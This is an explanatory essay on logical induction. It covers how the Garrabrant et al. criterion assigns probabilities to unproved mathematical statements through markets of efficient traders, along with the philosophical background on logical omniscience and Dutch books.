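# Logical induction as a model of reasoning without empirical feedback

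## Uncertainty that observation cannot settle

A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and revises those probabilities as it computes. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines it by a single requirement, that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profit by trading against the algorithm's probabilities. The definition was meant to fill an old gap in probability theory.

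Probability theory is the best-developed account of how to reason under uncertainty, but its standard form breaks down on a priori questions, even easy ones. People answer these questions by thinking rather than by observing the world. Mathematical questions are a priori, and so are many philosophical ones. No observation will show, for example, whether numbers exist, or whether a huge population of barely happy people would be better than a small population of very happy ones.

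### A coin and a digit

Someone who knows exactly which program a computer runs may still not know what it will output. Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish two reasons for this. The input may depend on a coin toss that the person did not see, or the program may print whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, which the person has not worked out.

Ignorance of the coin is empirical uncertainty. Thinking about it in a closed room is useless. Somebody has to look, and Bayes' theorem then gives a rule for revising beliefs in the light of what they saw. Ignorance of the digit is logical uncertainty: uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. The definition of π fixes every digit, so thinking in a closed room is exactly what helps. (Some philosophers use the same phrase for doubt about which logic is the correct one, as Jehle and Weatherson (2012) do in *Dogmatism, Probability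 and Logical Uncertainty*. That is a separate problem.)

In practice, people treat logical uncertainty much like empirical uncertainty. Yuan (2016) writes in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that people asked for the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of π will probably give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10, although the digit is not random. Mathematicians make similar but more refined estimates. Before any test for divisors, it is reasonable to give a large number N a probability of about 1/ln N of being prime, or roughly 1 in 230 for a hundred-digit number.

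All of these judgements are mistakes under the standard laws of probability. Garrabrant and colleagues show why. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose that φ is true.

1. Then φ is a theorem of arithmetic, and so is "if 1 + 1 = 2, then φ", because an if-then statement whose second half is a theorem is itself a theorem.
2. Whenever A implies B, the laws of probability require Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B).
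3. So φ must be at least as probable as "1 + 1 = 2", which means that it must be certain.

If φ is false, the same steps applied to its negation give φ probability 0, so 1/10 is ruled out in either case. The textbook theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. This assumption is called logical omniscience.

### The bets behind the laws

There is a good argument for the laws of probability, which makes it difficult to simply drop the offending one. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed the argument in the 1920s and 1930s, and *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) explains it carefully. It starts by linking belief to betting. A person who gives X probability p should be willing to pay any amount less than p × $10 for a ticket worth $10 if X is true and nothing otherwise.

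Suppose someone gives "it will rain tomorrow" a probability of 60%, and also gives "it will not rain tomorrow" 60%. A bookmaker sells them two tickets for $5.90 each, one that pays $10 if it rains and one that pays $10 if it doesn't. They spend $11.80 and get back $10, so they lose $1.80 whether or not it rains. A set of bets like this, which the person finds acceptable individually but which together guarantee a loss, is called a Dutch book. De Finetti proved that a person is safe from Dutch books exactly when their beliefs are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. Coherence seems a fair requirement for beliefs about rain, since the person could have noticed that 60 and 60 add up to more than 100.

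Now suppose someone gives a mathematical statement A a probability of 70% and another statement B a probability of 40%, and hence "not B" 60%. A and B are in fact equivalent, but the proof is long, and the bookmaker has seen it while the customer has not. The bookmaker sells the customer a $10 ticket on A for $6.90 and a $10 ticket on "not B" for $5.90. The tickets cost $12.80 together and exactly one of them pays, so the customer is sure to lose $2.80, and nothing in their own reasoning could have warned them. The philosopher Ellery Eells raised this problem in 1990. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) build on it in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, noting that a bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the customer lacks. The customer would have to be logically omniscient to be safe from every such bookmaker.

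A second argument for coherence, based on the accuracy of beliefs instead of money, reaches the same conclusion. But that conclusion is hard to accept in ordinary cases. Pettigrew's example is a first-year logic student who has just learned truth tables and must test the formula ((p → q) → p) → p. The formula is a logical truth, so on the standard theory the student should be certain of it from the start. But it seems sensible for the student to begin unsure and grow more confident as each of the four rows comes out true.

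### Earlier attempts at a repair

In 1950 the statistician I. J. Good recognized that coherence requires logical omniscience, and he suggested a weaker condition for reasoners with limits. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern Bayesian statistics, wanted a theory that accounted for the cost of thinking. He pointed out in 1967 that a person who must bet on a remote digit of π can comply fully with Bayesian theory only by computing the digit, even when the computation costs more than the prize.

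In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (2012), a reprint of a 1967 paper, Hacking took up Savage's challenge by changing what "certain to lose" means. In the usual argument it means losing in every logically possible world, but Hacking counted every world that the person's experience and reasoning have not yet ruled out. The customer who bet on A and "not B" had not ruled out a world in which A is true and B is false. In that world both tickets pay and the customer comes out $7.20 ahead, so by Hacking's standard the bets were not a Dutch book.

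Pettigrew developed this into a full theory, in which the ordinary laws of probability come to apply one at a time, as the reasoner learns the logical facts behind them. Suppose that sentence C is "A or B" but the reasoner has not noticed. For that reasoner there are eight possible worlds, one for each way of assigning true or false to A, B and C, and any assignment of probabilities to the three sentences is rational, even one that makes C less likely than A. Once the reasoner notices that C is "A or B", four worlds remain, and C must be at least as probable as A, at least as probable as B, and no more probable than the two added together. If the reasoner then learns that A and B cannot both be true, three worlds remain and the probability of C must equal the sum.

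Pettigrew argues that this does not excuse laziness, even though a person who never thinks about logic rules nothing out. The argument, which Hacking had already sketched, uses Good's theorem about the value of information. People ought to work out a logical fact whenever they expect the improvement in their later decisions to outweigh the effort. It is therefore irrational for a trained logician to doubt a trivial tautology, but not for a beginner. Omniscience remains the standard for a being that can think without effort.

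Daniel Garber came to the same problem in 1983 from the philosophy of science. Astronomers had known for more than half a century that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way that Newtonian theory could not explain, and in 1915 Einstein argued for the new field equations of general relativity because they explained the shift. On the Bayesian account, the shift should not have made Einstein more confident in the theory, because evidence that already has probability 1 cannot raise the probability of anything. Garber argues in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* that Einstein's confidence rose because he discovered that the theory entails the evidence, which a logically omniscient scientist would already have known. Garber also found it absurd to judge logical ignorance more harshly than empirical ignorance. In his view, it should be no more irrational not to know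 the smallest prime above one million than not to know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

Garber's remedy was to treat "the theory entails the evidence" as a sentence without internal structure, which can have a probability between 0 and 1 like any other. The philosopher David Corfield, commenting on Yuan's essay, gives a mathematical example. You have derived a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and you are 50% sure of it. A friend points out that when the height is zero, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. You already knew the area of a ring, but you hadn't noticed that your formula agrees with it. If you had assigned a 10% probability to the formula being wrong and still passing this test, your confidence should rise to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%.

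The arithmetic is correct, but nothing justifies the 50% and the 10%. Garber proved that sentences about entailment can take values strictly between 0 and 1 without incoherence, even if we require anyone certain of A and of "A entails B" to be certain of B, but he left the choice of values to the reasoner. Pettigrew's theory also leaves this choice open. For someone who has not computed the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of π, all ten answers are still possible, so the theory permits 10% for each, and it equally permits 99% for the digit 9. Most of us would distrust a person who held the second view for no reason. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this whole line of work shows how to relax the laws of probability until a proof is found, but not what to believe in the meantime. Savage had already pointed towards part of an answer, that a claim we know nothing special about should get a probability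 matching how often similar claims are true.

### How much feedback is left

No observation bears on the digits of π, but mathematical beliefs can still be corrected by calculation and proof. Someone who is 99% sure of the wrong digit finds out when the calculation finishes. Garrabrant and colleagues build this kind of feedback into their definition of a logical inductor, which receives a growing list of proved statements from what they call a deductive process. This process is like a slow, reliable theorem-prover, and the inductor's task is to assign accurate probabilities to statements before the proofs arrive.

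Enough computation will settle any digit of π, but a proof or refutation of a famous conjecture may come next year, in three centuries, or never. Partial results appear in the meantime, and it is unclear how much they should change one's confidence in the conjecture. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, but they could not say by how much.

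An independent sentence is one that a given set of axioms neither proves nor refutes, so a reasoner who works from those axioms alone will never settle it. Oddly, these are the only mathematical sentences that the standard theory allows a reasoner to doubt. Yuan explains that a coherent reasoner who accepts the usual axioms of arithmetic must be certain of everything they prove, but may remain unsure which of the many structures that satisfy the axioms is the true one.

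Philosophy is even worse off, because philosophers do not agree on what would settle a question. Arguments sometimes change minds, but philosophy has no equivalent of a theorem-prover whose results all sides accept. The standard theory does badly here too. The metaphysician David Lewis spent most of his career on questions such as the nature of causation and the existence of universals, whose answers, whatever they are, could not have been otherwise. Schwarz, a philosopher who has written on what he calls the problem of metaphysical omniscience, points out that Lewis's own theory of knowledge and mind leaves no room for such inquiry.

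Logical induction keeps the betting argument but limits the bookmaker, who could previously use any logical fact, to strategies that an efficient program could carry out. One could hold that resisting such strategies is necessary for good reasoning on a priori questions, that it is sufficient, or that it is a useful model of one part of good reasoning. If it is necessary, anyone whom an efficient strategy could exploit without limit is reasoning badly. Garrabrant and colleagues take the third view, writing that their criterion "captures a portion of what it means to do good reasoning about logical facts". They concede that their algorithm is impractical, and that it does not choose what to think about, which is a large part of what a good mathematician does.

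The choice between these positions matters little for the digits of π, because a bad opinion about a digit loses money as soon as the calculation finishes. It matters more as feedback becomes scarcer. If no ticket on an ethical claim ever pays, it is not obvious that anyone can exploit a foolish opinion about ethics. People who think about philosophical competence, the ability to reason well about philosophical questions, disagree about whether it would come with skill at predicting proofs.

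## How a logical inductor works

The definition of a logical inductor treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner must buy or sell shares at whatever prices it sets. A price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. If the prices have a systematic fault, a trader can repeatedly make money from it.

### Shares in sentences

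The bets are settled by a deductive process, which is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D<sub>1</sub> ⊆ D<sub>2</sub> ⊆ D<sub>3</sub> ⊆ …, where D<sub>n</sub> contains everything proved by the end of day n. In the standard example, D<sub>n</sub> holds every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. A community of mathematicians who add machine-checked proofs to a public database would also work.

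The inductor receives sentences as numbered labels, with no information about what they mean. It might learn that at least one of #92305 and #19666 is true and that #8517 is false, and it has to assign sensible probabilities to claims about arithmetic using only reports like these. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the labels could also stand for something outside mathematics, such as the bits of a webcam image, provided that some process settles their values over time.

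P<sub>n</sub>(φ) is the price of sentence φ on day n, a fraction between 0 and 1. A market is a computable sequence of price lists P<sub>1</sub>, P<sub>2</sub>, P<sub>3</sub>, …, like a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day. The reasoner has to record its beliefs as prices so that we can distinguish what it already believes from what it could work out. Most people know at a glance that 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count the ones to tell whether a long sum of ones is even.

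A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy T<sub>n</sub> for each day n in polynomial time, which means that its running time on day n stays below some fixed power of n. The strategy is a formula that turns prices, up to and including day n's, into orders, which are positive for purchases and negative for sales. One simple strategy compares the prices of φ and "not not φ", then buys the cheaper and sells the more expensive in a quantity equal to the difference in price. If φ costs $0.50 and "not not φ" costs $0.56, the trader buys 0.06 of a share in φ and sells 0.06 of a share in "not not φ", gaining $0.0036 regardless of what φ means.

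The formula must be continuous in the prices, so that a tiny change in a price produces only a tiny change in the order. The whole construction depends on this condition because the orders depend on today's prices, and the reasoner wants to choose today's prices in the light of the orders, which is circular. Consider a sentence χ that means "the price of this sentence today is below 0.50". (Gödel showed how to build such sentences in arithmetic.) Suppose that a trader could switch abruptly, buying one share of χ if the price is below 0.50 and selling one otherwise. The trader would then profit at every price. At 0.49, for example, χ is true and the trader pays 49 cents for a share worth a dollar, while at 0.50, χ is false and the trader receives 50 cents for a worthless share. A continuous rule that buys at 0.49 and sells at 0.51 must order nothing at some price in between, and the reasoner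 can choose that price. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the condition as giving traders only finite-precision access to the prices.

### What counts as exploitation

Many bets will stay open for a long time, so we need a way to value a trader's holdings in the meantime. A world W is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence in D<sub>n</sub> true. A plausible world can be mathematically impossible. For example, a world in which the 87,653rd digit of π is both a 3 and a 7 remains plausible until the deductive process has released enough theorems to exclude it. This definition is close to Hacking's proposal to count every world that a person has not yet ruled out. It is also practical, because a program can fill in truth tables to find out which combinations of true and false are still plausible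 for any finite list of sentences.

A trader's net worth on day n in a given world, written W(T<sub>1</sub> + … + T<sub>n</sub>), is its cash plus the value of its shares, where each share is worth $1 if its sentence is true in that world and nothing otherwise. The trader exploits the prices if its net worth, taken over every day n and every world that is plausible on day n, is bounded below but not above. A market meets the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no trader exploits it, and such a market is called a logical inductor.

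Suppose that a sentence and its negation each have a price of $0.60 every day. A trader sells one share of each and takes in $1.20. In every plausible world, exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the trader owes exactly $1.00 and makes $0.20 without needing a proof of either sentence. If it repeats the trade every day, it is $20 ahead after 100 days. Its net worth never falls below zero and would grow without limit, so a logical inductor cannot keep such prices forever.

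Some traders have to wait for a proof before they are sure to profit. Suppose that a share of "1 + 1 = 2" always costs $0.50, that a trader buys one share a day, and that the proof arrives on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, and its nine shares are still worthless in some plausible worlds, so its net worth in those worlds is −$4.50. From day 10 every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, and after n days the trader is n/2 dollars ahead. The trader has exploited the market because its profit grows without limit, while its possible loss was never more than $4.50.

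If the deductive process never settles the sentence, a trader who buys one share a day at 0.50 does not exploit the market. After n days, the trader is n/2 dollars ahead in the plausible worlds where the sentence is true and n/2 dollars behind in the others, so its possible losses grow without limit, as do its possible gains. Unsettled sentences can still lead to exploitation if their prices are inconsistent with each other. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of two sentences φ and ψ, neither of which has a proof, although "φ or ψ" does. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 0.20 and ten of ψ at 0.30, for a total of 5 dollars. Once "φ or ψ" is proved, the shares are worth at least 10 dollars in every plausible world, so the trader is at least 5 dollars ahead even though the deductive process never settles which sentence is true.

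This criterion is much more lenient than the classical requirement that a reasoner accept no Dutch book. The bookmaker who knew that two sentences A and B were equivalent won 2.80 from a customer who did not. A trader with the same fact written into its program can win the same amount from a logical inductor, repeatedly, for as long as the prices of A and B differ in the same way. The criterion permits this as long as the total winnings of any one efficient trader have some ceiling, however high.

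### Finding prices that no trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, for every deductive process, a program can set such prices, and they did so by constructing one. The result is not obvious, because there are infinitely many traders and each can base its orders on the current day's prices. The algorithm combines all the traders into one, then chooses prices each day at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing.

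The algorithm begins with a list of all efficient traders, meaning those that run in polynomial time. No general method can determine whether a given program runs in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day n, it runs a program for at most the number of steps that the paired polynomial allows. If the program has not produced a valid strategy by then, it trades nothing that day. The list therefore contains every efficient trader and no inefficient ones. The algorithm starts using one more entry each day, so it handles at most n entries on day n.

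Some of these traders have no limit on their losses, which could hide another trader's gains when the algorithm adds their trades together. The algorithm therefore makes copies of each trader with budgets of 1 dollar, 2 dollars, 3 dollars and so on. A copy can never lose more than its budget in any plausible world. Suppose a copy with a 5-dollar budget is already 4 dollars down in its worst plausible world, and its next order would lose another 2 dollars there. The algorithm halves the order, which limits the total loss to 5 dollars, and the copy never trades again. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses by definition. If its losses never reach 40 dollars in any plausible world, its copy with a 40-dollar budget makes the same trades as the original.

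Next, the algorithm adds up the orders of all the copies to form one combined trader, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2<sup>−(k+b)</sup>. These weights shrink so quickly that the combined trader can never be more than 2 dollars down in any plausible world, even if every copy loses its whole budget. But if any single copy's gains are unbounded, the combined trader's gains are too. For example, the copy of trader 3 with a budget of 5 dollars has a weight of 1/256. When this copy has won 10,240 dollars, it has contributed 40 dollars to the combined trader, which is still at least 38 dollars ahead after any losses from the other copies. So if any trader exploits the market, the combined trader exploits it too.

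The remaining step is to set the prices. In a simple case, only two traders are active, they trade in a single sentence, and at price p their weighted orders are 10(0.7 − p) and 5(0.4 − p) shares. The first trader buys when the price is below 0.7 and sells when it is above, and the second does the same at 0.4. Their net demand is 9 − 15p, which is zero at p = 0.6. At that price the first trader buys one share and the second sells one, so the combined trader holds nothing and cannot gain whether the sentence is true or false. The price is also a reasonable compromise, since it is the average of 0.7 and 0.4 with the first trader's opinion counted twice as much as the second's.

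With many sentences, the order for one can depend on the prices of all the others, so solving for the prices one at a time no longer works. Garrabrant and colleagues use a rule that adjusts all the prices at once, adding to each price the net order for that sentence and cutting the result off at 0 or 1. A list of prices for k sentences is a point in a k-dimensional cube, and because the orders are continuous, the rule moves nearby points to nearby points. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every continuous rule that takes a cube into itself leaves at least one point unmoved. For a single sentence, this is true because a continuous curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge must meet the diagonal.

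At a price list that the rule does not move, one of three things is true of each sentence:

- The net order is zero, so the combined trader neither gains nor loses.
- The combined trader is buying, but the price is already 1, so it pays a dollar for a share that can never be worth more than a dollar.
- The combined trader is selling, but the price is already 0, so it gives shares away.

The combined trader therefore gains nothing in any world. The theorem guarantees that such prices exist but doesn't show how to find them. In the two-trader example, applying the rule repeatedly from a price of 0.5 gives 1, then 0, then 1 again, and never reaches 0.6. The exact prices may also be irrational, in which case a program could not write them down in full. So the algorithm goes through all possible lists of fractions until it finds one at which the combined trader gains at most 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars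 on day n in every world. It can check each list because only finitely many sentences are involved.

The combined trader can gain at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar over all time. If any trader exploited the prices, the combined trader would gain without limit, so no trader exploits them.

The step that sets the prices uses neither logic nor the deductive process, so the algorithm learns only through the traders' budgets. Until a proof of φ arrives, a trader that buys φ uses up its budget, because its shares are worthless in some plausible worlds. The proof eliminates those worlds, so the trader can keep buying. A trader that has been selling φ now has a net loss in every plausible world, and its copies drop out one after another. Copies with larger budgets last longer, but each extra dollar of budget halves a copy's weight, so the trader has less and less effect on prices.

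Garrabrant and colleagues think this use of traders explains much of the method's success. The usual way to pool experts is to have each one make predictions, then give more weight to the more accurate ones. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction from the 1960s, which inspired their work, pools all computable hypotheses in roughly this way. A trader, by contrast, can contribute without predicting anything. If the prices of φ and its negation add up to much less than 1, a trader can improve them by buying both, even with no information about whether φ is true. Each trader can specialise in one small pattern, and the market combines their contributions.

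### Where the prices end up

Proofs that logical inductors have some good property usually show that a trader could exploit any prices that lacked it. The simplest case is convergence. Suppose the price of φ fell below 0.40 and rose above 0.60 infinitely often. A trader could buy one share when the price was below 0.40, sell it when the price was above 0.60, and repeat. It would make at least 0.20 per round trip, so its profits would grow without limit, though it would never own more than one share. A trader cannot exploit a logical inductor this way, so the price of φ converges to a limit, P<sub>∞</sub>(φ).

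The full proof has to change this trader's rule in two ways. First, the rule is abrupt, so the trader in the proof instead buys and sells gradually as the price moves through a narrow range, which reduces its profit on each round trip but does not remove it. Second, the trader must keep its purchases small. If it bought 10 shares in the first round, 100 in the second and 1,000 in the third, it might profit every time and still not count as exploiting the market, because there would be no limit to how much it could lose in some plausible world before it sold.

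The trader profits from changes in the price of φ and never needs a share to pay out. The argument therefore does not depend on whether φ is true or provable, and the price converges even if the deductive process never settles φ.

The limit prices also obey the laws of probability. Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that three conditions are enough for this: theorems have probability 1, refutable sentences have probability 0, and if two sentences cannot both be true, the probability of "A or B" is the probability of A plus the probability of B. If the price of a theorem converged to 0.90, a trader could wait until the theorem was proved and the price was close to its limit, then buy a share every day and gain about 0.10 each time. If the price of a refutable sentence converged to a number above 0, a trader could profit in the same way by selling shares. For the third condition, suppose that A and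 B cannot both be true and that their prices converge to 0.30 and 0.40, while the price of "A or B" converges to 0.75. Once the deductive process has ruled out the worlds in which both are true, a trader can sell a share of "A or B" for about 0.75 and buy one share each of A and B for a total of about 0.70. The payouts cancel out in every plausible world, so the trader keeps about 0.05 and can repeat the trade every day.

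A logical inductor therefore approaches classical coherence without ever being logically omniscient. It never becomes fully coherent, and no other program could. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, proved that no program can compute probabilities for the sentences of arithmetic that respect everything the axioms prove. If one could, you could go through the sentences in order and accept each one or its negation, always keeping the joint probability of everything accepted so far above zero. This would give a computable set of answers to every question in arithmetic, consistent with the axioms, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out. The best a program can do is make guesses that eventually approach the right probability.

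Mercier and colleagues see little value in such guesses, because we can never tell how close a guess is to the final value, or even whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on results that hold only in the limit, but they usually know how fast their estimates improve as the sample grows. Mercier and colleagues conclude that without such a rate, a probability that a program can compute only in the limit is as useless to finite beings as one that no formula can define.

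The limit prices of a logical inductor are probabilities of this kind, and Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no program can compute a bound on how fast prices converge to them. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence φ and any margin, a day by which the price of φ will be within that margin of 1 if φ is provable. We could then search for a proof of φ while also searching for a margin whose deadline has passed without the price coming within that margin of 1. If φ is provable, the first search succeeds. If φ is not provable, a logical inductor's limit price for it is below 1, so the second search succeeds. Together, the searches would decide whether any given sentence is provable, which no general method can do.

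Coherence in the limit is a weak property. A reasoner could give 100% to both "this program outputs 0" and "this program outputs 1", run the program, and correct both figures when it sees the result. The mistake would not affect its beliefs in the limit, but it would still be bad reasoning. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that an algorithm Abram Demski published in 2012 was already coherent in the limit. They think the main appeal of logical inductors is that their beliefs become reasonable before the proofs arrive.

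### The seventeen desiderata

There is no agreed test for good reasoning under logical uncertainty, so Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 conditions that philosophers, statisticians and logicians had proposed, then checked their algorithm against each one.

| | Desideratum | What it requires | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computable approximability | A program can compute the probabilities and refine them over time | Yes |
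| 2 | Coherence in the limit | With unlimited time to think, the probabilities obey the laws of probability | Yes |
| 3 | Approximate coherence | Claims known to exclude each other get probabilities adding up to at most 1, even before anyone settles them | Yes |
| 4 | Learning of statistical patterns | Without better information, a claim gets the frequency with which similar claims are true | Yes |
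| 5 | Calibration | About 30% of the claims given a probability of 30% are true | Yes |
| 6 | Non-dogmatism | No extreme beliefs without a proof | Yes |
| 7 | Uniform non-dogmatism | Every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list keeps some probability | Yes |
| 8 | Universal inductivity | Given enough time, the reasoner predicts sequences of observations at least as well as Solomonoff's ideal method, apart from a constant amount of error | Yes |
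| 9 | Approximate Bayesianism | Conditional probabilities approximately follow Bayes' theorem | Yes |
| 10 | Introspection | The reasoner knows what it believes | Yes |
| 11 | Self-trust | The reasoner expects its future beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones | Yes |
| 12 | Approximate inexploitability | Nobody can run a Dutch book against the reasoner in practice | Yes |
| 13 | Gaifman inductivity | Belief in a general claim approaches certainty as the reasoner sees all its instances | No |
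| 14 | Efficiency | The algorithm is fast enough to use | No |
| 15 | Decision rationality | The reasoner can direct its thinking towards the claims that matter for a decision | No |
| 16 | Counterpossible questions | The reasoner gives sensible answers about what would follow if a mathematical truth were false | Unclear |
| 17 | Use of old evidence | Facts already known can support a newly invented theory | Unclear |

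The algorithm was built to meet only two of these conditions, the first and the twelfth. Conditions 2 to 11 follow from the logical induction criterion as theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues count this as evidence for the criterion, just as the classical Dutch book argument is more credible because it supports many sensible rules. The evidence is fairly strong, because different people proposed the conditions for different reasons, decades before the criterion existed. But the algorithm often meets a condition only in the limit, or with errors that vanish slowly, and Garrabrant and colleagues accept that readers may disagree about how well it does on some of them. They are also unsure whether the strong form of introspection that some logicians have defended is desirable.

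The algorithm fails conditions 13, 14 and 15 for different reasons. Condition 13 conflicts with conditions 1 and 2, so no algorithm could meet all three. The algorithm fails condition 14 because of how it searches for prices. The framework is not designed to meet condition 15. You cannot tell a logical inductor to concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, or on other claims that might help to settle it.

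The question of counterpossibles is more open. In 1993, a mathematician asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false might have answered that non-modular elliptic curves would exist. Now that the theorem has been proved, any answer is logically valid, including that 1 equals 2, but the old answer still seems better. Until a theorem is proved, a logical inductor has to account for worlds in which it is false, and the inductor's beliefs about those worlds are probably sensible if the proof takes a long time. Garrabrant and colleagues hope this is true but have not proved it.

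### An impractical algorithm and a useful criterion

The algorithm is far too slow to be practical. If the traders place orders for just 20 sentences one day, and we consider only prices in whole cents, there are about 10<sup>40</sup> possible price lists. Checking just one may require considering about a million combinations of true and false. Garrabrant and colleagues do not give a running time, which depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the fractions. Their definition leaves that order open. They expect every logical inductor to face a trade-off between the time it spends on each day's prices and the number of days it needs to come close to the limit.

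The guarantee against exploitation is also very loose. The combined trader never gains more than 1 dollar, and the other copies in it never lose more than 2 dollars in total, so the copy of trader k with budget b can win at most 3 × 2<sup>k+b</sup> dollars. For the thousandth trader on the list, with a budget of 1 dollar, this ceiling has 302 digits. Any finite ceiling satisfies the criterion, but one this high gives no protection on any human timescale.

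Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use". They compare their work to Solomonoff's theory, which describes an ideal way to predict any computable sequence of observations but which no program can carry out. The central idea of Solomonoff's theory, to consult many experts, reward accuracy and penalise complexity, is nevertheless common in statistics and machine learning. The researchers hope logical induction will lead to a similar recipe for logical uncertainty.

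The criterion matters more than the algorithm. Convergence, coherence in the limit and conditions 3 to 11 hold for any prices that meet the criterion, however a program computes them, so they would also hold for a much faster logical inductor if someone found one. The algorithm's main purpose is to show that the criterion can be met. This needed proof because other attractive requirements in this field had turned out to be impossible. In 2013 Marcus Hutter and colleagues described a way to assign probabilities to logical sentences that had many of the properties people wanted, but that same year Will Sawin and Demski proved that no program could even approximate it.

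Other researchers can use the criterion as a definition without running a logical inductor. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, considers a program that must judge whether another program will cooperate with it, when it has found no proof either way. He offers logical induction as a precise description of how such a program could adjust its confidence as new proofs arrive.

You can change a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days, and the result is still a logical inductor. Its prices could be nonsense for the first million years and still meet the logical induction criterion, provided that they were good from then on, because a trader can win only a finite amount in the meantime. This weakens the view that meeting the criterion is sufficient for good reasoning, since a reasoner can meet it and still be badly wrong about everything today. The criterion is also hard to apply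 to people. Nobody places bets on infinitely many days, so no human record of opinions could strictly violate it. We can still ask whether somebody's way of forming opinions, if it continued forever, would leave a pattern of mistakes that an efficient trader could exploit.

The time limit for traders determines which patterns a logical inductor must learn. The limit matters only for infinite families of facts, because any single logical fact, however hard it was to discover, can be written into a trader's program from the start. For example, a trader that could compute the 10<sup>n</sup>th digit of π on day n would exploit a market that priced every possible digit at 0.10. If no polynomial-time method can predict these digits, the market may keep its prices at 0.10.

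The definition has to limit traders' running time. A trader with enough time could run the market's own program, find out today's price for χ, the sentence about its own price, and place a fixed order on the winning side. If it repeated this with new sentences of the same kind, waiting for each bet to pay before making the next, it would exploit any computable market. But the limit does not have to be polynomial time. In their 2017 summary, Garrabrant and colleagues call the choice "not crucial to the definition", and they picked it mainly because polynomial-time functions are convenient to combine. Traders limited to linear time would give a less capable reasoner that might run faster.

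Allowing exponential-time traders would make the criterion stricter, but a market that meets the stricter version can be built from any polynomial-time logical inductor. The inductor's prices on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the nth day is 2 raised to the power 2<sup>n</sup>, become the daily prices of a new market, with the deductive process slowed down to match. No exponential-time trader can exploit this new market. By the nth of these days, a polynomial-time trader in the original market has enough time to carry out the exponential-time trader's calculations and make the same trades. If those trades were profitable without limit, the polynomial-time trader would exploit the original market, which no such trader can do. The choice of time limit therefore affects how soon a logical inductor's prices must reflect a pattern more than whether they ever will.

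## A distant digit of π

Questions about the digits of π suit logical induction better than any other a priori questions. A known method will answer each one, so the only difficulty is the wait. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) mentions games and decision problems by Joseph Halpern and Caspar Oesterheld that depend on logical questions. All of those questions can also be answered by a known method, because a game has to pay out at some fixed time.

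The theorems about logical inductors concern infinite sequences of claims, because the logical induction criterion allows bad prices on any finite number of days. Let φ<sub>n</sub> be the claim that the 10<sup>n</sup>th digit of π is a 7, and consider P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>), the price of the nth claim on day n. On day 20, the inductor has to price a claim about the 100-quintillionth digit. A program can write this claim down at once, but every known method of finding the digit takes more than 10<sup>20</sup> steps. Garrabrant and colleagues often use a sequence that grows even faster, based on the Ackermann function. Its first three claims are about the 3rd, 7th and 61st digits, and the fourth is about a digit whose position is too large a number for anyone to write out in full.

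### Theorems before their proofs

Suppose a program can write down the nth sentence of a sequence, φ<sub>n</sub>, in time polynomial in n, and the axioms prove every sentence in the sequence. Then P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) approaches 1 as n grows. If the axioms instead refute every sentence, P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) approaches 0. Garrabrant and colleagues call this result provability induction.

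The length of the proofs makes no difference. Even if the proof of the nth sentence arrives only on day 10<sup>n</sup>, the price must be close to 1 by day n, once n is large enough. "Logical Induction" describes this as learning the pattern "in a timely manner". For any margin, there is a day N after which the price of the nth sentence on day n is always within that margin of the right value. The paper sets no limit on how large N can be.

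"Logical Induction" gives the example of a program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although the axioms cannot prove this as a general rule. They can prove it for any particular input, because a record of the program's run is a proof. A logical inductor learns to expect, by day n, that the output on the nth input will be one of the three, even if running the program on that input would take millions of years. The paper compares the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could check some of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas and then reasonably trust the next one.

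The proof uses a trader that would profit if the price of the nth sentence on day n fell below 0.90 infinitely often. The trader buys one share at such a price, waits for the sentence to be proved, gains at least 10 cents, and then repeats the process. It never has more than 90 cents at stake, and its profits grow without limit.

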